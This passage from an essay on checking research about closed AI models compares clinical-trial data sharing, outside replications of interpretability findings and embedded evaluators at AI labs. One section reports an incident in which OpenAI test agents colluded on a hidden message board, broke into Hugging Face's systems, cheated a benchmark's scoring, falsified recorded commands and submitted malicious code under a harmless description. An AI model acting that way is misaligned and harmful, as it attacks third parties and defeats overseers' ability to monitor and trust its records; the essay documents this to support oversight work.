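A third project sampled 62 trials from YODA, CSDR and Vivli, and the researchers expected to reproduce more than 90% of them. They did not finish the work. Naudet reports in *Inferential reproducibility of therapeutic research* that the team withdrew its data requests in early 2024 after delays in peer review and in signing contracts, some of them due to COVID-19. By then one researcher had re-analysed 21 trials: all six from YODA, 15 from Vivli and none of the 22 from CSDR. Eighteen were reproducible, and the other three still needed a second statistician's check, so the final number could be higher.

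In the most recent case, described in *Supporting Reanalysis and Reuse of Clinical Trial Data* (2025), five teams at one event received the same data from CAO/ARO/AIO-04, a trial of treatment for rectal cancer. All five reproduced the main result, on how long patients lived without the disease returning. Some also tried other software or statistical models. The teams had trouble with incomplete protocols and broken links. The organisers consulted the original investigators, which the rules for outside replicators in economics forbid.

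These results look much better than those of an earlier review. Ebrahim and colleagues (2014) found 37 published re-analyses of trials, 13 of which (35%) implied different conclusions from the originals.

| Study | How it chose the trials | Same conclusion on re-analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Ebrahim and colleagues | Re-analyses that someone had published | 24 of 37 (65%) |
| Naudet and colleagues | All eligible trials in two journals | 16 of 17 (94%) |
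| Siebert and colleagues | Random sample of trials behind approved medicines | 10 of 10 (100%) |
| Naudet's unfinished study | Random sample from three platforms | 18 of 21 (86%), with three awaiting a second check |

How each study found its trials probably explains much of the gap. Researchers are more likely to re-analyse a trial they already doubt, and journals are more likely to publish a surprise than a confirmation. Few of the re-analyses in the 2014 review came from fully independent authors, so many were by original investigators returning to their own data, perhaps with a new method. The 65% is therefore weak evidence about trials in general, and the higher figures are weak evidence about trials whose owners withheld the data.

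The first certified re-runs of closed-model studies will have the same selection problem. Their failure rate may overstate how much of this research is wrong if certifiers check only findings that someone has challenged, or understate it if developers volunteer the studies. A journal could avoid both biases by choosing some of the studies at random.

### Few people ask to check

Researchers often request trial data to verify earlier findings, but few of the resulting papers do so. At YODA, 24 of the first 100 requests for Johnson & Johnson data were at least partly meant to validate earlier research. Anthony, Pellen and colleagues (2021), in *Social media attention and citations of published outputs from re-use*, searched for all papers published from the three platforms' data by the end of 2019 and found 89. Only three (3.4%) re-analysed a trial to test its original result, while most of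 the others addressed new questions or combined several trials. Of the 89 papers, 28 used YODA data, including one of the three re-analyses.

The two percentages don't measure quite the same thing, because a request could have several purposes and some projects were still under way. The 3.4% is also old, from a time when Vivli had no published re-uses; it now lists 646. But *Status, use and impact of sharing individual participant data from clinical trials*, a wider review by Ohmann, Moher and colleagues, also found that re-analyses were rare and that nobody had requested most of the available data.

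The three re-analyses that did appear were useful. One contradicted the original paper on Study 329, which had called the antidepressant paroxetine effective and generally well tolerated in adolescents. Another suggested that the TORCH trial had overestimated its treatment's effect. The third confirmed the results of the SMART-AF trial. Two challenges out of three is far more than we would expect from the random samples, but researchers already knew that Study 329 was misreported before they re-analysed it.

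Low demand can also end access. After its two commissioned reviews, Medtronic offered the rhBMP-2 data to anyone with a good proposal. Four teams applied, YODA approved all four, and two finished. No requests came after January 2014, and Medtronic withdrew the data in the summer of 2015.

This is a problem for Vilhuber's argument that the threat of a check keeps authors careful. The threat may still work when hardly anyone carries it out, and nobody has measured whether drug companies report more accurately because YODA exists. But a developer that opens a restricted environment should expect few sceptics to apply. Somebody has to commission and pay for checks of important findings, as YODA did with York and Oregon.

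### Where the comparison with closed models holds

Independent panels should also work well for closed models. Johnson & Johnson gave YODA the final decision over access to its data, and later extended the arrangement to medical devices and then to consumer products. Ross and colleagues report no case of a researcher passing the data on. That is encouraging, but 82 projects is a small sample, and leaked weights would harm a model developer far more than leaked trial data would harm a drug company. A panel for closed models would need members who understand security as well as science.

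Analysis plans need almost no adaptation, since the invented team has already registered one and a certifier can do the same. Secure workspaces can also be used, with the drawbacks that YODA's users describe. Researchers who study a model's internals often write their own tools, so a fixed list of approved software would hamper them more than it hampers medical statisticians.

### Where it breaks down

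Researchers share a trial's data after the trial has ended, so the data stay the same. They fit on an ordinary disk, and doctors still prescribe the same medicine years later. A model, by contrast, needs expensive hardware to run, and its developer may replace it within months. The 18 months that York and Oregon took would be too long for many model snapshots.

The US Food and Drug Administration can also examine a trial's patient-level data before it approves a drug, so companies have strong reasons to keep good records. Trials come with protocols, dated amendments and well-established statistical methods. These practices help explain why re-analysts so often agree with the original results. The invented classifier study has had no such scrutiny, so it would be wrong to assume that 10 out of 10 studies like it would pass.

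The custodian's conflict of interest also differs. Drug companies and model developers both test their own products and profit from good results. But once a drug company has placed a trial's data on a platform, it no longer controls the computer on which outsiders analyse them. The developer in the invented study runs the model, the machine and the logs. It may also have its own staff working on deception classifiers, which would make it a scientific rival of the team it admits.

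YODA's procedure could backfire if it were used for checking closed models. Johnson & Johnson reads each proposal to see whether the company is already doing something similar, and two withdrawn requests turned into collaborations with it. Those collaborations may have been good for the research, but a critic of a closed model who became the developer's co-author would no longer be an independent check.

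### Features worth copying

Several of the platforms' practices would suit a restricted environment for closed models:

- **An outside body decides on access.** The developer checks whether the request is feasible and safe, within a deadline, and the outside body publishes that review with its own. The developer's security staff may need the applicants' names, but the people who judge the science don't.
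- **The developer lists every snapshot it holds**, including those it won't share, with a reason for each.
- **Two teams check the most important findings**, without contact with each other. Both should start before the result becomes a public controversy, while the snapshot still exists.
- **One analyst works blind.** This person gets the registered plan, the questions and the activations, but not the team's code or its 90%. If the team's training and test items overlapped, as in the earlier example, an analyst who built new sets from the plan would probably get about 87.5%, and the gap would lead someone to compare the two programs.
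- **The original team can come back.** YODA let the two completed Medtronic projects keep their data for five years in case anyone questioned the results. The invented team can't keep the weights, but the developer could promise to readmit it for the same purpose.
- **Safety findings go to more than one place.** CSDR's researchers must tell both the company and the regulators about a safety concern as soon as they identify one. A team that found a serious flaw in a closed model could have to tell the developer and a government AI institute.

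Standard contracts would help with all of these. CSDR says that applicants who accept its standard agreement get through the contract stage much faster. A developer could publish, in advance, a standard agreement that includes the certifier's right of entry.

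## Testing a finding from outside the environment

Most of the invented team's peers will never have access to the developer's environment, but they can still test parts of its claim. They can look for the same effect in open-weight models, check through the public interface whether the closed model behaves as the finding implies, or ask another AI company to repeat the study on its own model. Only re-running the original study can confirm the count of 1,800, but outside tests can show whether the finding holds beyond one snapshot, and sometimes whether the team misinterpreted its result.

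### Choosing an open-weight model and keeping the method fixed

The open-weight model should resemble the closed one in whatever matters for the claim, such as size, training data, or the later training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) warns that the available models are not a representative sample of possible ones, because most were built to serve particular research or commercial interests. It suggests the Pythia and OLMo 2 families for more controlled comparisons.

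The method should stay the same when a finding is tested on another model, so that a different result is more likely to come from the model. Anthropic made this easier by releasing tools for circuit tracing, which maps how a model's internal features influence one another as it produces an answer. The tools work on open-weight models such as Gemma-2-2b and Llama-3.2-1b. Neuronpedia, a website for research on model internals, presents replications and extensions by researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, EleutherAI, Decode and Goodfire AI.

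### Rhymes planned in advance

In 2025, Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic reported that Claude 3.5 Haiku settles on a rhyme before it starts a line. Given "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model wrote a second line ending in "rabbit". The researchers used a transcoder, an auxiliary model that breaks activations down into features that ideally each stand for one concept. Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break. Suppressing them and injecting a feature for "green" changed the ending only when the researchers did it at the line break. In a test on 25 other poems, the line ended with the injected word 70% of the time.

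Outsiders had neither the model nor the transcoder, so they used open-weight models. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) gave the same line to Google's Gemma-2-2B. Gemma wrote "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit", which rhymes, but the model's activations showed no evidence of a plan. The rhyme seemed to come from cues that combined late in the line.

In *Planning or Improvisation?*, Jacopin (2026) split the original claim into three parts and tested seven combinations of four models (0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters) and six public transcoders.

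| Part of the claim | Result in the small models |
|---|---|
| The intervention works at only one position | Held in all seven combinations, but changed the generated text in only two |
| That position is the line break | Not found; it was at or next to the end of the prompt, just before the rhyme |
| The line break already carries the planned word | Not found |

The success in the top row is weaker evidence than it looks. Most randomly chosen features also had their largest effect at the end of the prompt, though it was far smaller, so we can learn little about rhyming from the location.

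Jacopin's method also differed from Anthropic's. Anthropic had found its features by tracing back from a finished line, but no tool could do this for the public transcoders. Jacopin instead searched for features that push the model towards particular words, and this search could miss a feature that represents a plan. The last test avoided the problem by using no transcoder. It copied all the activations at the line break from a nearly identical poem with a different rhyme. The rhyme changed in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the copying, and the test could have detected an effect of 1.4%. A plan at the line break is therefore unlikely in these models. Jacopin says the result limits the original finding but does not refute it.

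Planning does appear in an easier task. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) asked Qwen-3 models to continue sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is". A model that will write "accountant" must first write "an". The two smallest models, with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters, always used "a". The 14-billion model got more than 80% of the "an" cases right, and accuracy rose steadily across the sizes in between. Switching off the features for the planned word made correct answers less likely, and strengthening them fivefold corrected many wrong ones. But on 985 rhyming couplets, even the large models seldom planned far ahead. Ameisen works at Anthropic and Hanna did the research on an Anthropic fellowship, so this was not a fully independent check.

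### Detecting an injected concept

Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, tested whether Claude models can report changes to their own activations. He added to a model's activations a pattern representing a concept, then asked the model whether it detected an injected thought. At the best settings, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 met all his criteria, which included naming the concept, on about 20% of trials.

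That figure comes from *Emergent introspection does not replicate on Llama 3.1 405B*, a LessWrong post that reports repeating the test on one of the largest open-weight models. The 400 trials covered two concepts, five injection strengths and two prompts, with 20 trials per combination. None succeeded, and there were no false alarms in 80 trials without an injection.

The post lists reasons for doubt, including lower numerical precision, different injection software and the small number of concepts. The number of concepts is a serious weakness. Macar and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, ran a similar test on Gemma 3 27B with 500 concepts. The model detected 242 of them about 66% of the time and the other 258 only about 9% of the time. If Llama's concepts divide in the same way, two random ones would both come from the harder group about 27% of the time:

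(258 / 500) × (257 / 499) ≈ 0.27

Repeating each concept 200 times doesn't help with this. But both concepts had worked on Claude, so the result counts against the idea that any large assistant model would behave as Claude did.

The choice of prompt can also make a real finding fail to replicate. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) injected concepts into the first part of a conversation with Qwen2.5-Coder-32B and asked about them later. The model gave "yes" a probability of 0.3%. After reading a document on how such detection might work, it gave "yes" a probability of 39.9% with an injection and 0.8% without one. The same document reduced Llama-3.3-70B's accuracy from 75.2% to 37.9%. Keeping the prompt fixed doesn't guarantee a fair comparison, so a peer should try several prompts.

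An outside test can also suggest another explanation for the original result. On Llama 3.1 8B, *Detecting the Disturbance* (2025) found that injections made some answers more likely overall, which fully explained the model's apparent success at yes-or-no detection. But the model still did far better than chance at identifying which of ten sentences the researchers had disturbed. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) questions whether a model that detects injections has any representation of its own states, since it may just be sensitive to irregular input.

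These results don't show that Claude's answers had the same cause. Two commenters on the LessWrong post agreed that a decisive control test would have to run on Claude, which only Anthropic could do. A peer who can't run the test can still publish exactly what it is and ask the custodian to run it.

### A shared workspace

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) reported that a small set of activation patterns in Claude Sonnet 4.5 represents the concepts the model is ready to mention, and that many other computations use these patterns. They found the patterns with the Jacobian lens, which estimates how a tiny change in the activations at one layer would change the words the model produces later. When they replaced the pattern for Spanish with the one for French while the model processed a Spanish passage, the model identified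 the language as French.

Anthropic gave an advance draft to Neel Nanda, who leads the language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind. For their replication, he and two junior researchers used Qwen 3.6 27B and built the lens from 25 prompts instead of 1,000. *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, by Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, includes the replication alongside comments from neuroscientists and philosophers.

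| Test | Result on Qwen 3.6 27B |
|---|---|
| Text in several languages, and text with typing errors | Replicated |
| Telling the model to think about a concept | Moderate success |
| Swapping a concept and asking the model to report it | Weak but positive effect |
| Facts that need two steps | Swapping the final answer worked better than swapping the step before it, so the test was inconclusive |
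| Poetry and arithmetic | Failed |

Nanda considers the core claims replicated. He thinks the failures in poetry and arithmetic may have come from experimenter error or a less capable model. That may be right, but one could explain almost any failed replication the same way.

### When a failure counts against the finding

The usual objection to this kind of test is that open-weight models are smaller than the closed model and trained differently, so a failure is not evidence about the original study. Nosek and Errington (2020), in *What is replication?*, define a replication as a study for which any outcome would count as evidence about the earlier claim. If the original team would dismiss every failure by calling the model too small, the test doesn't meet this definition. The peer therefore has to design the test so that it can also show whether the model's size explains a failure.

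Researchers can test a finding on a series of models that differ mainly in one respect. *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) tested whether Llama models could tell which sentence the researchers had disturbed. The 1-billion-parameter model did no better than chance, the 3-billion model was right about 65% of the time, and the 8-billion model about 88%. The smallest model's failure therefore looks like an effect of scale. If all three had stayed at chance, anyone claiming that models have this ability would have had to assume that it starts above 8 billion parameters.

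Researchers can also test a series of models that differ in training. Macar and colleagues tested OLMo-3.1-32B at each published stage of its training. The early versions often claimed to detect an injection when there was none. False alarms fell to about zero only after the model had trained on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. Someone who tested only an early version would have reported a failure without seeing that the result depends on the training stage.

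The peer can also register a prediction in advance, with the original team's agreement if possible. Another LessWrong post, *Small models have a global workspace*, fixed its tests and thresholds before most of the data existed. Its author applied the Jacobian lens to questions that need an intermediate fact, and swapped that fact for another. In two sizes of GPT-2, a model from 2019, none of 22 swaps changed the answer as predicted. In three Qwen3 models from 2025, between 38% and 49% did. If the true rate in GPT-2 were 38%, the chance of no successes in 22 independent attempts would be

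0.62²² ≈ 0.00003

Size is a poor explanation for the difference, because the larger GPT-2 has 355 million parameters and the smallest Qwen3 has 600 million. Assistant training doesn't explain it either, since the highest rate came from a Qwen3 model that had none. The numbers are small, and comparing two model families can't show whether the data, the architecture or something else caused the difference. But GPT-2 is a useful negative control, because it shows the method doesn't find a workspace in every model.

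### The invented study on open-weight models

A peer could take four models from one open-weight family, with 2, 8, 30 and 120 billion parameters, and reuse the team's questions, code and 40 settings. Each model would write its own answers. The peer should choose the best setting on one set of items and score it on another.

Before training any classifiers, the peer has to check that each model gives false answers when told to, because a model that ignores the instruction produces no deception to detect. Jacopin had a similar problem, since the models never rhymed with a bare prompt but did 78% of the time after suitable priming.

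The team and the peer then register their predictions. The team might predict that accuracy will rise with size and reach at least 75% in the largest model. Guessing would give 50%, with a sampling error of about 1.1 points on 2,000 items.

| Result at 2, 8, 30 and 120 billion parameters | Likely reading |
|---|---|
| 55%, 66%, 77%, 86% | The signal grows with scale, and the closed model fits the trend |
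| 90%, 91%, 90%, 90% | The finding holds widely, but the signal may be something simple |
| 50%, 51%, 49%, 50% | The team's prediction was wrong; the signal is specific to the closed model, starts above 120 billion, or comes from an error |

The middle row isn't necessarily the best outcome for the team, because the classifiers could be detecting the instruction to lie, as Kumar's may have done. The bottom row would be a good reason to ask for a certifier, though it wouldn't prove that the team made a mistake.

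### Predictions for the public interface

Outside researchers can also test a finding against the closed model's answers, if the finding implies something about them. Dehaene and Naccache, two neuroscientists who commented on the workspace paper, reasoned that a workspace with limited capacity should cause interference between tasks. Anthropic later found that asking Claude to hold a concept in mind while doing arithmetic made it moderately worse at the arithmetic. This kind of test needs only prompts, so anyone with access to a model's public interface can run it. It is weaker evidence than reading the activations, because a longer instruction might worsen the model's performance for some other reason.

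The invented team's claim also leads to a prediction. In the earlier labelling example, the model correctly answered 300 of the 1,000 questions on which it was told to lie. Suppose the reviewer lets the team publish the questions and the classifier's verdict on each, but not the model's answers. A peer can then ask the public model the same questions, with the same instruction, and mark the new answers true or false.

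If the classifier detects false answers, they should be much more common among the items it flagged as deceptive than among the rest. Given 700 false answers and 300 correct ones, a classifier that flags 90% of false answers and 10% of correct ones would flag 630 + 30 = 660 items and leave 70 + 270 = 340. If it detects only the instruction, it would flag 90% of both, or 630 + 270 = 900 items, and leave 70 + 30 = 100.

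| What the classifier detects | False answers among flagged items | False answers among the other items |
|---|---|---|
| Deception | 630 of 660 (95%) | 70 of 340 (21%) |
| The instruction to lie | 630 of 900 (70%) | 70 of 100 (70%) |

Some of the new answers will differ from the old ones, which would narrow the gap in the top row, but random changes are unlikely to erase a 74-point difference. A peer who finds about 70% in both groups therefore has good evidence that the classifier responds to the instruction, without having seen any activations.

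### Checking which model is answering

This conclusion depends on whether the public interface serves the model that the team studied. If the developer has since updated the model or changed its filters, the prediction may fail for that reason alone. Any customer can run a test that uses only the text of the answers, whereas attestation requires support from the operator's hardware.

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, describe one. The tester collects answers from a trusted source and from the interface, using the same prompts and settings. For each pair of answers to the same prompt, the test counts the positions where both have the same token. It then calculates

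average matches within the trusted set + average matches within the interface set − 2 × average matches between the sets

The tester adds the number of matching answers within each set and subtracts twice the number between the sets. If one model wrote both sets, answers match about as often between them as within them, so the result is close to zero. With 12 matches within each set and 9 between them, the result is 12 + 12 − 18 = 6. To find out whether 6 is more than chance would produce, the tester shuffles the answers between the two sets many times and recalculates the result each time. The test reports a difference if fewer than 5% of the shuffles give a value at least as large as the original, so it wrongly reports one in about 5% of comparisons between identical models.

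The test detected a typical alteration 77.4% of the time, using 25 prompts and an average of ten answers per prompt, each up to 50 tokens long. The alterations included storing the weights at lower precision and adding a hidden watermark to the text. The test was much weaker at distinguishing 16-bit weights from 32-bit ones. It always detected a swap for an unrelated model, but detected swaps between some Llama models only about 75% of the time. An update to a closed model may be more like these harder-to-detect Llama swaps.

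Gao and colleagues applied the test to 31 commercial services offering Llama models in summer 2024, at a cost of less than $1 per service, and found that 11 differed from Meta's published weights. If all 31 had matched the weights, the test's 5% false-alarm rate would have produced only one or two alarms.

*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) reports weaker results. On smaller models with lower-precision weights, the test's detection rate stayed below 20% and was usually near 5%, no better than the false-alarm rate. The paper also measured large differences between copies of the same model, which it attributes to different serving software. Both papers used 50-token answers, so the gap between their results suggests that the test's power depends heavily on the model and the set-up. A peer who gets no alarm should report that the test found no difference, not that the models are identical.

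Nobody outside the developer has a closed model's weights to use as a trusted source, but Gao and colleagues note that earlier answers from the same interface will also do. During its visit, the invented team should therefore collect about 250 answers each from the public interface and the snapshot. Comparing the two sets shows whether the public product already differed from the snapshot, perhaps because of a system prompt. A peer can later compare new answers from the public interface with the stored ones from that interface. A peer who runs the test every month for a year has a 46% chance of at least one false alarm (1 − 0.95¹² ≈ 0.46), so an alarm should lead to a second test on fresh answers.

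*DiFR* describes an alternative that compares one answer from the interface with about 100 from a reference model, using the reference model's token probabilities. An outside peer can't do this for a closed model, but a certifier inside the environment could.

### Repeating the study at another laboratory

Another company with its own large closed model can test a finding while avoiding much of the objection about scale. Because it has its own staff and software, it is unlikely to repeat a coding mistake, and a competitor has some motive to find one. The test may not require much computing. Nanda built a Jacobian lens for a Qwen model with 397 billion parameters in about an hour on eight Nvidia H200 processors, using four prompts. He wrote that the method seemed worth replicating on Google's Gemini, mainly for audits.

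Outsiders can't check a second company's result any more than they can check the first. The second model was also trained differently, so a failure to reproduce the finding is still ambiguous unless both teams registered a prediction. And even competitors could both profit from a positive result, for example if customers would welcome news that a simple classifier can detect deception.

In the invented study, the second company would need only the public part of the replication package, and neither company would have to show the other its weights. The second company should register its plan, log every setting it tries, and commit to publishing the result whichever way it comes out.

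## Relying on independent reviewers who are let inside

A certifier can confirm that the hypothetical team's count of 1,800 is reproducible, but not whether the developer prepared the snapshot specially or whether the team dropped an awkward set of questions before registering its plan. To find out, someone has to read internal documents and question the people who did the work. A developer can let an independent reviewer do this and publish a judgement. Readers can't see most of the evidence behind that judgement, so they have to assess it by how much the reviewer could see and was free to report.

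### Six days at OpenAI

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were working on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which they must break into a program through one particular flaw. OpenAI let two people from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, investigate the agents' behaviour. On 26 August the three published a joint report, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

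OpenAI meant to isolate the agents from one another, but the reviewers found that about 1,200 of them had communicated through an unauthorised message board and about 700 had joined the attack. Earlier accounts put the number of attackers at one or two, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). The cheating usually began with agents whose tasks were impossible to solve as instructed. The agents seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring program worked, not to steal the answers.

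OpenAI first offered the reviewers two days on its premises, then invited them back twice.

| Visit | Material and purpose |
|---|---|
| 29–31 July | About 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of the break-in |
| 5–6 August | Questions to staff about how OpenAI had put the data together, and further experiments |
| 15–16 August | 1,196 transcripts from a simpler search for any agent that had used the message board |

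The two overlapping sets contain about 1,300 transcripts in total, including the models' written reasoning. The reviewers also had 1.2 million message board entries, which they pieced together into more than 70,000 messages and files. They also spoke with nine OpenAI researchers.

The extra visits changed the findings. At first the reviewers thought "PHASEONE", a word that kept appearing on the board, was a stage of some large project. On the third visit they learned that it was an agent's name. By then they could also test whether the material was complete, by picking 100 messages at random and looking for the transcript in which an agent had written each one. They estimated that they had transcripts from the agents behind well over 95% of the board's activity. Some transcripts had gaps, so the share of activity they could read was a little over 90%.

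### What the reviewers could not settle

OpenAI set the dates the investigation covered, 26 June to 13 July, and the two sides agreed on seven questions, one of which OpenAI had added. The agreement left out how the behaviour arose in training, whether OpenAI's safeguards were adequate, how well it had investigated the incident, and the agents' attack on OpenAI's own infrastructure, which continued after 13 July. Shortly before the investigation, The Decoder reports, METR had proposed that outsiders should lead or review inquiries into the worst incidents, and that they should be able to run the models and analyse the training data. In this case, the reviewers could not analyse the main model's training data. They also could not run the model, because OpenAI had shut it down for its own researchers as well.

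The records were not fully reliable. By 19 July, the day before OpenAI copied the message board, the agents had administrator rights over the system that held it. The reviewers think it unlikely that agents changed the board, but they can't rule it out. In about 7% of the transcripts, agents made the record show a different command from the one that ran, though every case the reviewers found was a small test. A tamper-evident log with outside witnesses would have exposed later deletions, but not commands that were already false when they were recorded.

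Many transcripts were millions of tokens long, so the reviewers had GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading. About 5% of the agents in the attack were copies of the same model. Sol often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about. In one case, an agent used stolen credentials to submit malicious code with a harmless-looking description, and Sol's summary didn't make clear that this was deceptive. The reviewers never caught Sol lying, but they aren't confident they would have noticed.

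OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the report, apart from a general description of the scope and terms. The private version quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning. OpenAI allowed 30 in the public version, so the reviewers paraphrased others and marked the paraphrases. According to a statement on the first page, OpenAI removed nothing else important to the conclusions, except where the report notes it.

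The reviewers took no payment, but they used roughly $400,000 worth of free API credits. They also changed some of their report's structure, emphasis and tone after comments from OpenAI. They knew that a company might not invite investigators back after a damaging report, and they write that this affected some of their wording and redactions, though they stand by their conclusions.

OpenAI published its own account on the same day, at 37 pages to the outside report's 91, according to Fortune (2026). Both describe the main model as an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, but the reviewers got that information from OpenAI. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* also says that the outside assessment informed its analysis. Agreement between the two reports is therefore not independent confirmation. They differ mainly in coverage, since OpenAI also investigated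 why its safeguards had failed. The reviewers did not see OpenAI's report before publication and did not check its claims, so readers have only OpenAI's account of the safeguards.

### Reviewing a developer's unpublished evidence

A reviewer can also assess a developer's written argument without investigating an incident. In 2025, METR did this for Anthropic's pilot report on the risk of sabotage by its models. METR read an unredacted draft of Anthropic's internal review and sample data from its alignment tests. It also asked Anthropic to complete a checklist confirming the assumptions that METR's assessment depended on. Anthropic did so, but METR could not publish the answers.

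The next review, from March 2026, handled secrecy better. METR (2026) read Anthropic's sabotage risk report on Claude Opus 4.6, including passages removed from the public version. In its full review, METR discusses the general nature of those redactions and whether it agrees with Anthropic's reasons for them. It also tries to mark each place where a conclusion depends on non-public evidence. For another Anthropic report, on the risks of automating AI research, METR read five passages missing from the public version and received answers to more than two dozen questions, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*.

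This kind of review is closer to refereeing a paper than to re-running a study. In the invented case, a reviewer would read all 40 scores and the discarded question files and say whether the 90% is a fair summary, without running the classifier again. Reading takes far less time than re-running and needs no special hardware, but a reviewer who only reads would miss a fault that shows up only when the code runs.

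### The September pledges and what followed

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to place independent evaluators inside the company, and OpenAI's Sam Altman pledged to do the same. Altman spoke of "employee-like access" to internal systems. At the end of the month, both companies signed a voluntary agreement at the White House that includes a promise to work with an outside auditor or evaluator.

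In difficult negotiations, both companies at first wanted considerable control over what evaluators could publish, because they feared leaks of trade secrets (*Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a Reuters story carried by NDTV). In October, OpenAI fired three employees. Two of them believe they were fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this and says they broke its rules on handling sensitive information (*AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*, a CNBC article reposted by Formosa Deportiva, 2026). One of the two says former colleagues are now afraid to speak to outsiders, which would make a reviewer's interviews less useful whichever account of the firings is right.

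Anthropic's first named evaluator was the consulting firm Accenture. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that Anthropic pays Accenture directly and that the two already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the company they assess.

On 15 October, Anthropic announced that METR had started work at the company with employee-like access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to its safety work, because some of it would help malicious actors or competitors, so it wants outsiders to examine the evidence and report their conclusions. Anthropic is planning three levels of access. Evaluators at the first level, which currently include the biosecurity non-profit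 SecureBio, need Anthropic's approval to publish. Evaluators at the second and third levels, including METR at the third, can publish without it.

OpenAI followed on 16 November with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. The table compares METR's terms at Anthropic with Apollo's at OpenAI, which are the most fully documented of the four.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
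|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people for four months |
| Access | Company hardware, an office, and roughly the same internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessors | Code, training data, results and model checkpoints for agreed claims, models and periods |
| Off limits | Customer data, legally privileged information, model architecture | Whatever OpenAI withholds because sharing is infeasible, insecure or would expose intellectual property |
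| Redactions | Narrowly defined; METR can challenge them publicly | Allowed for confidential information, not because a finding is unfavourable; Apollo can explain their effect |
| Final say on findings | METR | Apollo, but it can't use what staff tell it unless OpenAI confirms it formally or Apollo can establish it independently |

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats Apollo's right to explain the limits of its work as essential to the agreement. If OpenAI declines to confirm something an employee said, Apollo can report that it declined. That is a real protection, though readers still wouldn't learn what the employee said.

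Critics say that OpenAI's terms fall short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organisations seem free to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replies in the same article that no standards exist yet for this kind of work, that it expects to deepen the access over time, and that assessors can ask to speak to other employees. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), welcomes the choice of organisations but agrees that the terms don't give them employee-level access.

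The four projects also differ considerably. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date and can set its own priorities within that run. Transluce has six weeks to examine how well OpenAI's internal tests detect behaviours such as deception, according to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Like the invented team, Goodfire will analyse model internals, but it will do so mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, an arrangement Mowshowitz compares to contract work. Apollo's visit will last four months and has no announced start date, but it can't finish before mid-March 2027.

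### The Facebook election studies

The closest precedent comes from social science. In 2020, Meta worked with outside academics to study how Facebook and Instagram affected people during the US presidential election. Talia Stroud of the University of Texas and Joshua Tucker of New York University led the academic team and chose its 15 other members, according to Tech Policy Press. The first four papers appeared in *Science* and *Nature* in July 2023.

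Meta paid for the study, but the academics took no money from the company. They had the final say over the design, the interpretation and the wording of the papers, while Meta could refuse anything that threatened users' privacy or broke a legal obligation. Meta's *Groundbreaking Studies Could Help Answer the Thorniest Questions About Social Media* (2023) describes the academics as having full operational and intellectual independence.

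The project also had an official observer, Michael Wagner of the University of Wisconsin–Madison. Over three years he sat in on about 350 online meetings, read drafts, emails and governing documents, and interviewed people on both sides. He concluded in *Science* that the research was rigorous and trustworthy but that the project was not a model for others, because it had produced "independence by permission". He explained why in an interview with Justin Hendrix, *Examining the Meta 2020 US Election Research Partnership* (Hendrix, 2023).

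The academics never had the raw data on individual users. They would have had to become temporary Meta employees to get it, and they had decided against any financial tie. They checked the code and used a shared screen to watch Meta's researchers run analyses. They could test changes such as switching a user's feed to reverse chronological order, but Meta did not let them invent new features to test.

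They also depended on Meta's staff to tell them what was possible. One team asked for data on who follows whom, and Meta refused. After *Science* had accepted the paper, a Meta researcher mentioned that the team could have used a different kind of network data, which another team in the project had. Wagner couldn't tell whether this was concealment or a misunderstanding. Former Meta employees had told him that its researchers would answer a precise question truthfully but were unlikely to volunteer anything.

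The order of the papers also mattered. Meta's researchers recommended finishing the experiments on users' feeds first, and expected these to show the smallest effects. The first headlines then suggested that Facebook wasn't to blame for polarisation. Wagner also sees an innocent reason for starting with the experiments, since they are quicker to analyse and leading journals like them. But a company that can't change any result may still influence which results the public hears about first.

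Nick Clegg, a senior executive at Meta, then said that the four papers added to evidence that its platforms' key features alone have little harmful effect on polarisation. Wagner and *Science* both objected that he had gone beyond what the papers showed. Meta had wanted to publish the statement before the papers came out, but held it back when Stroud and Tucker protested.

An observer like Wagner could be useful in the invented study. Suppose the developer's engineer tells the team that activations from the last 20 layers are unavailable, when another of the developer's engineers has been using them all year. The log would show only that the team analysed ten other layers. An observer who attends the meetings and can talk to both engineers might notice that the activations were available.

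### Terms that make a reviewer's word worth more

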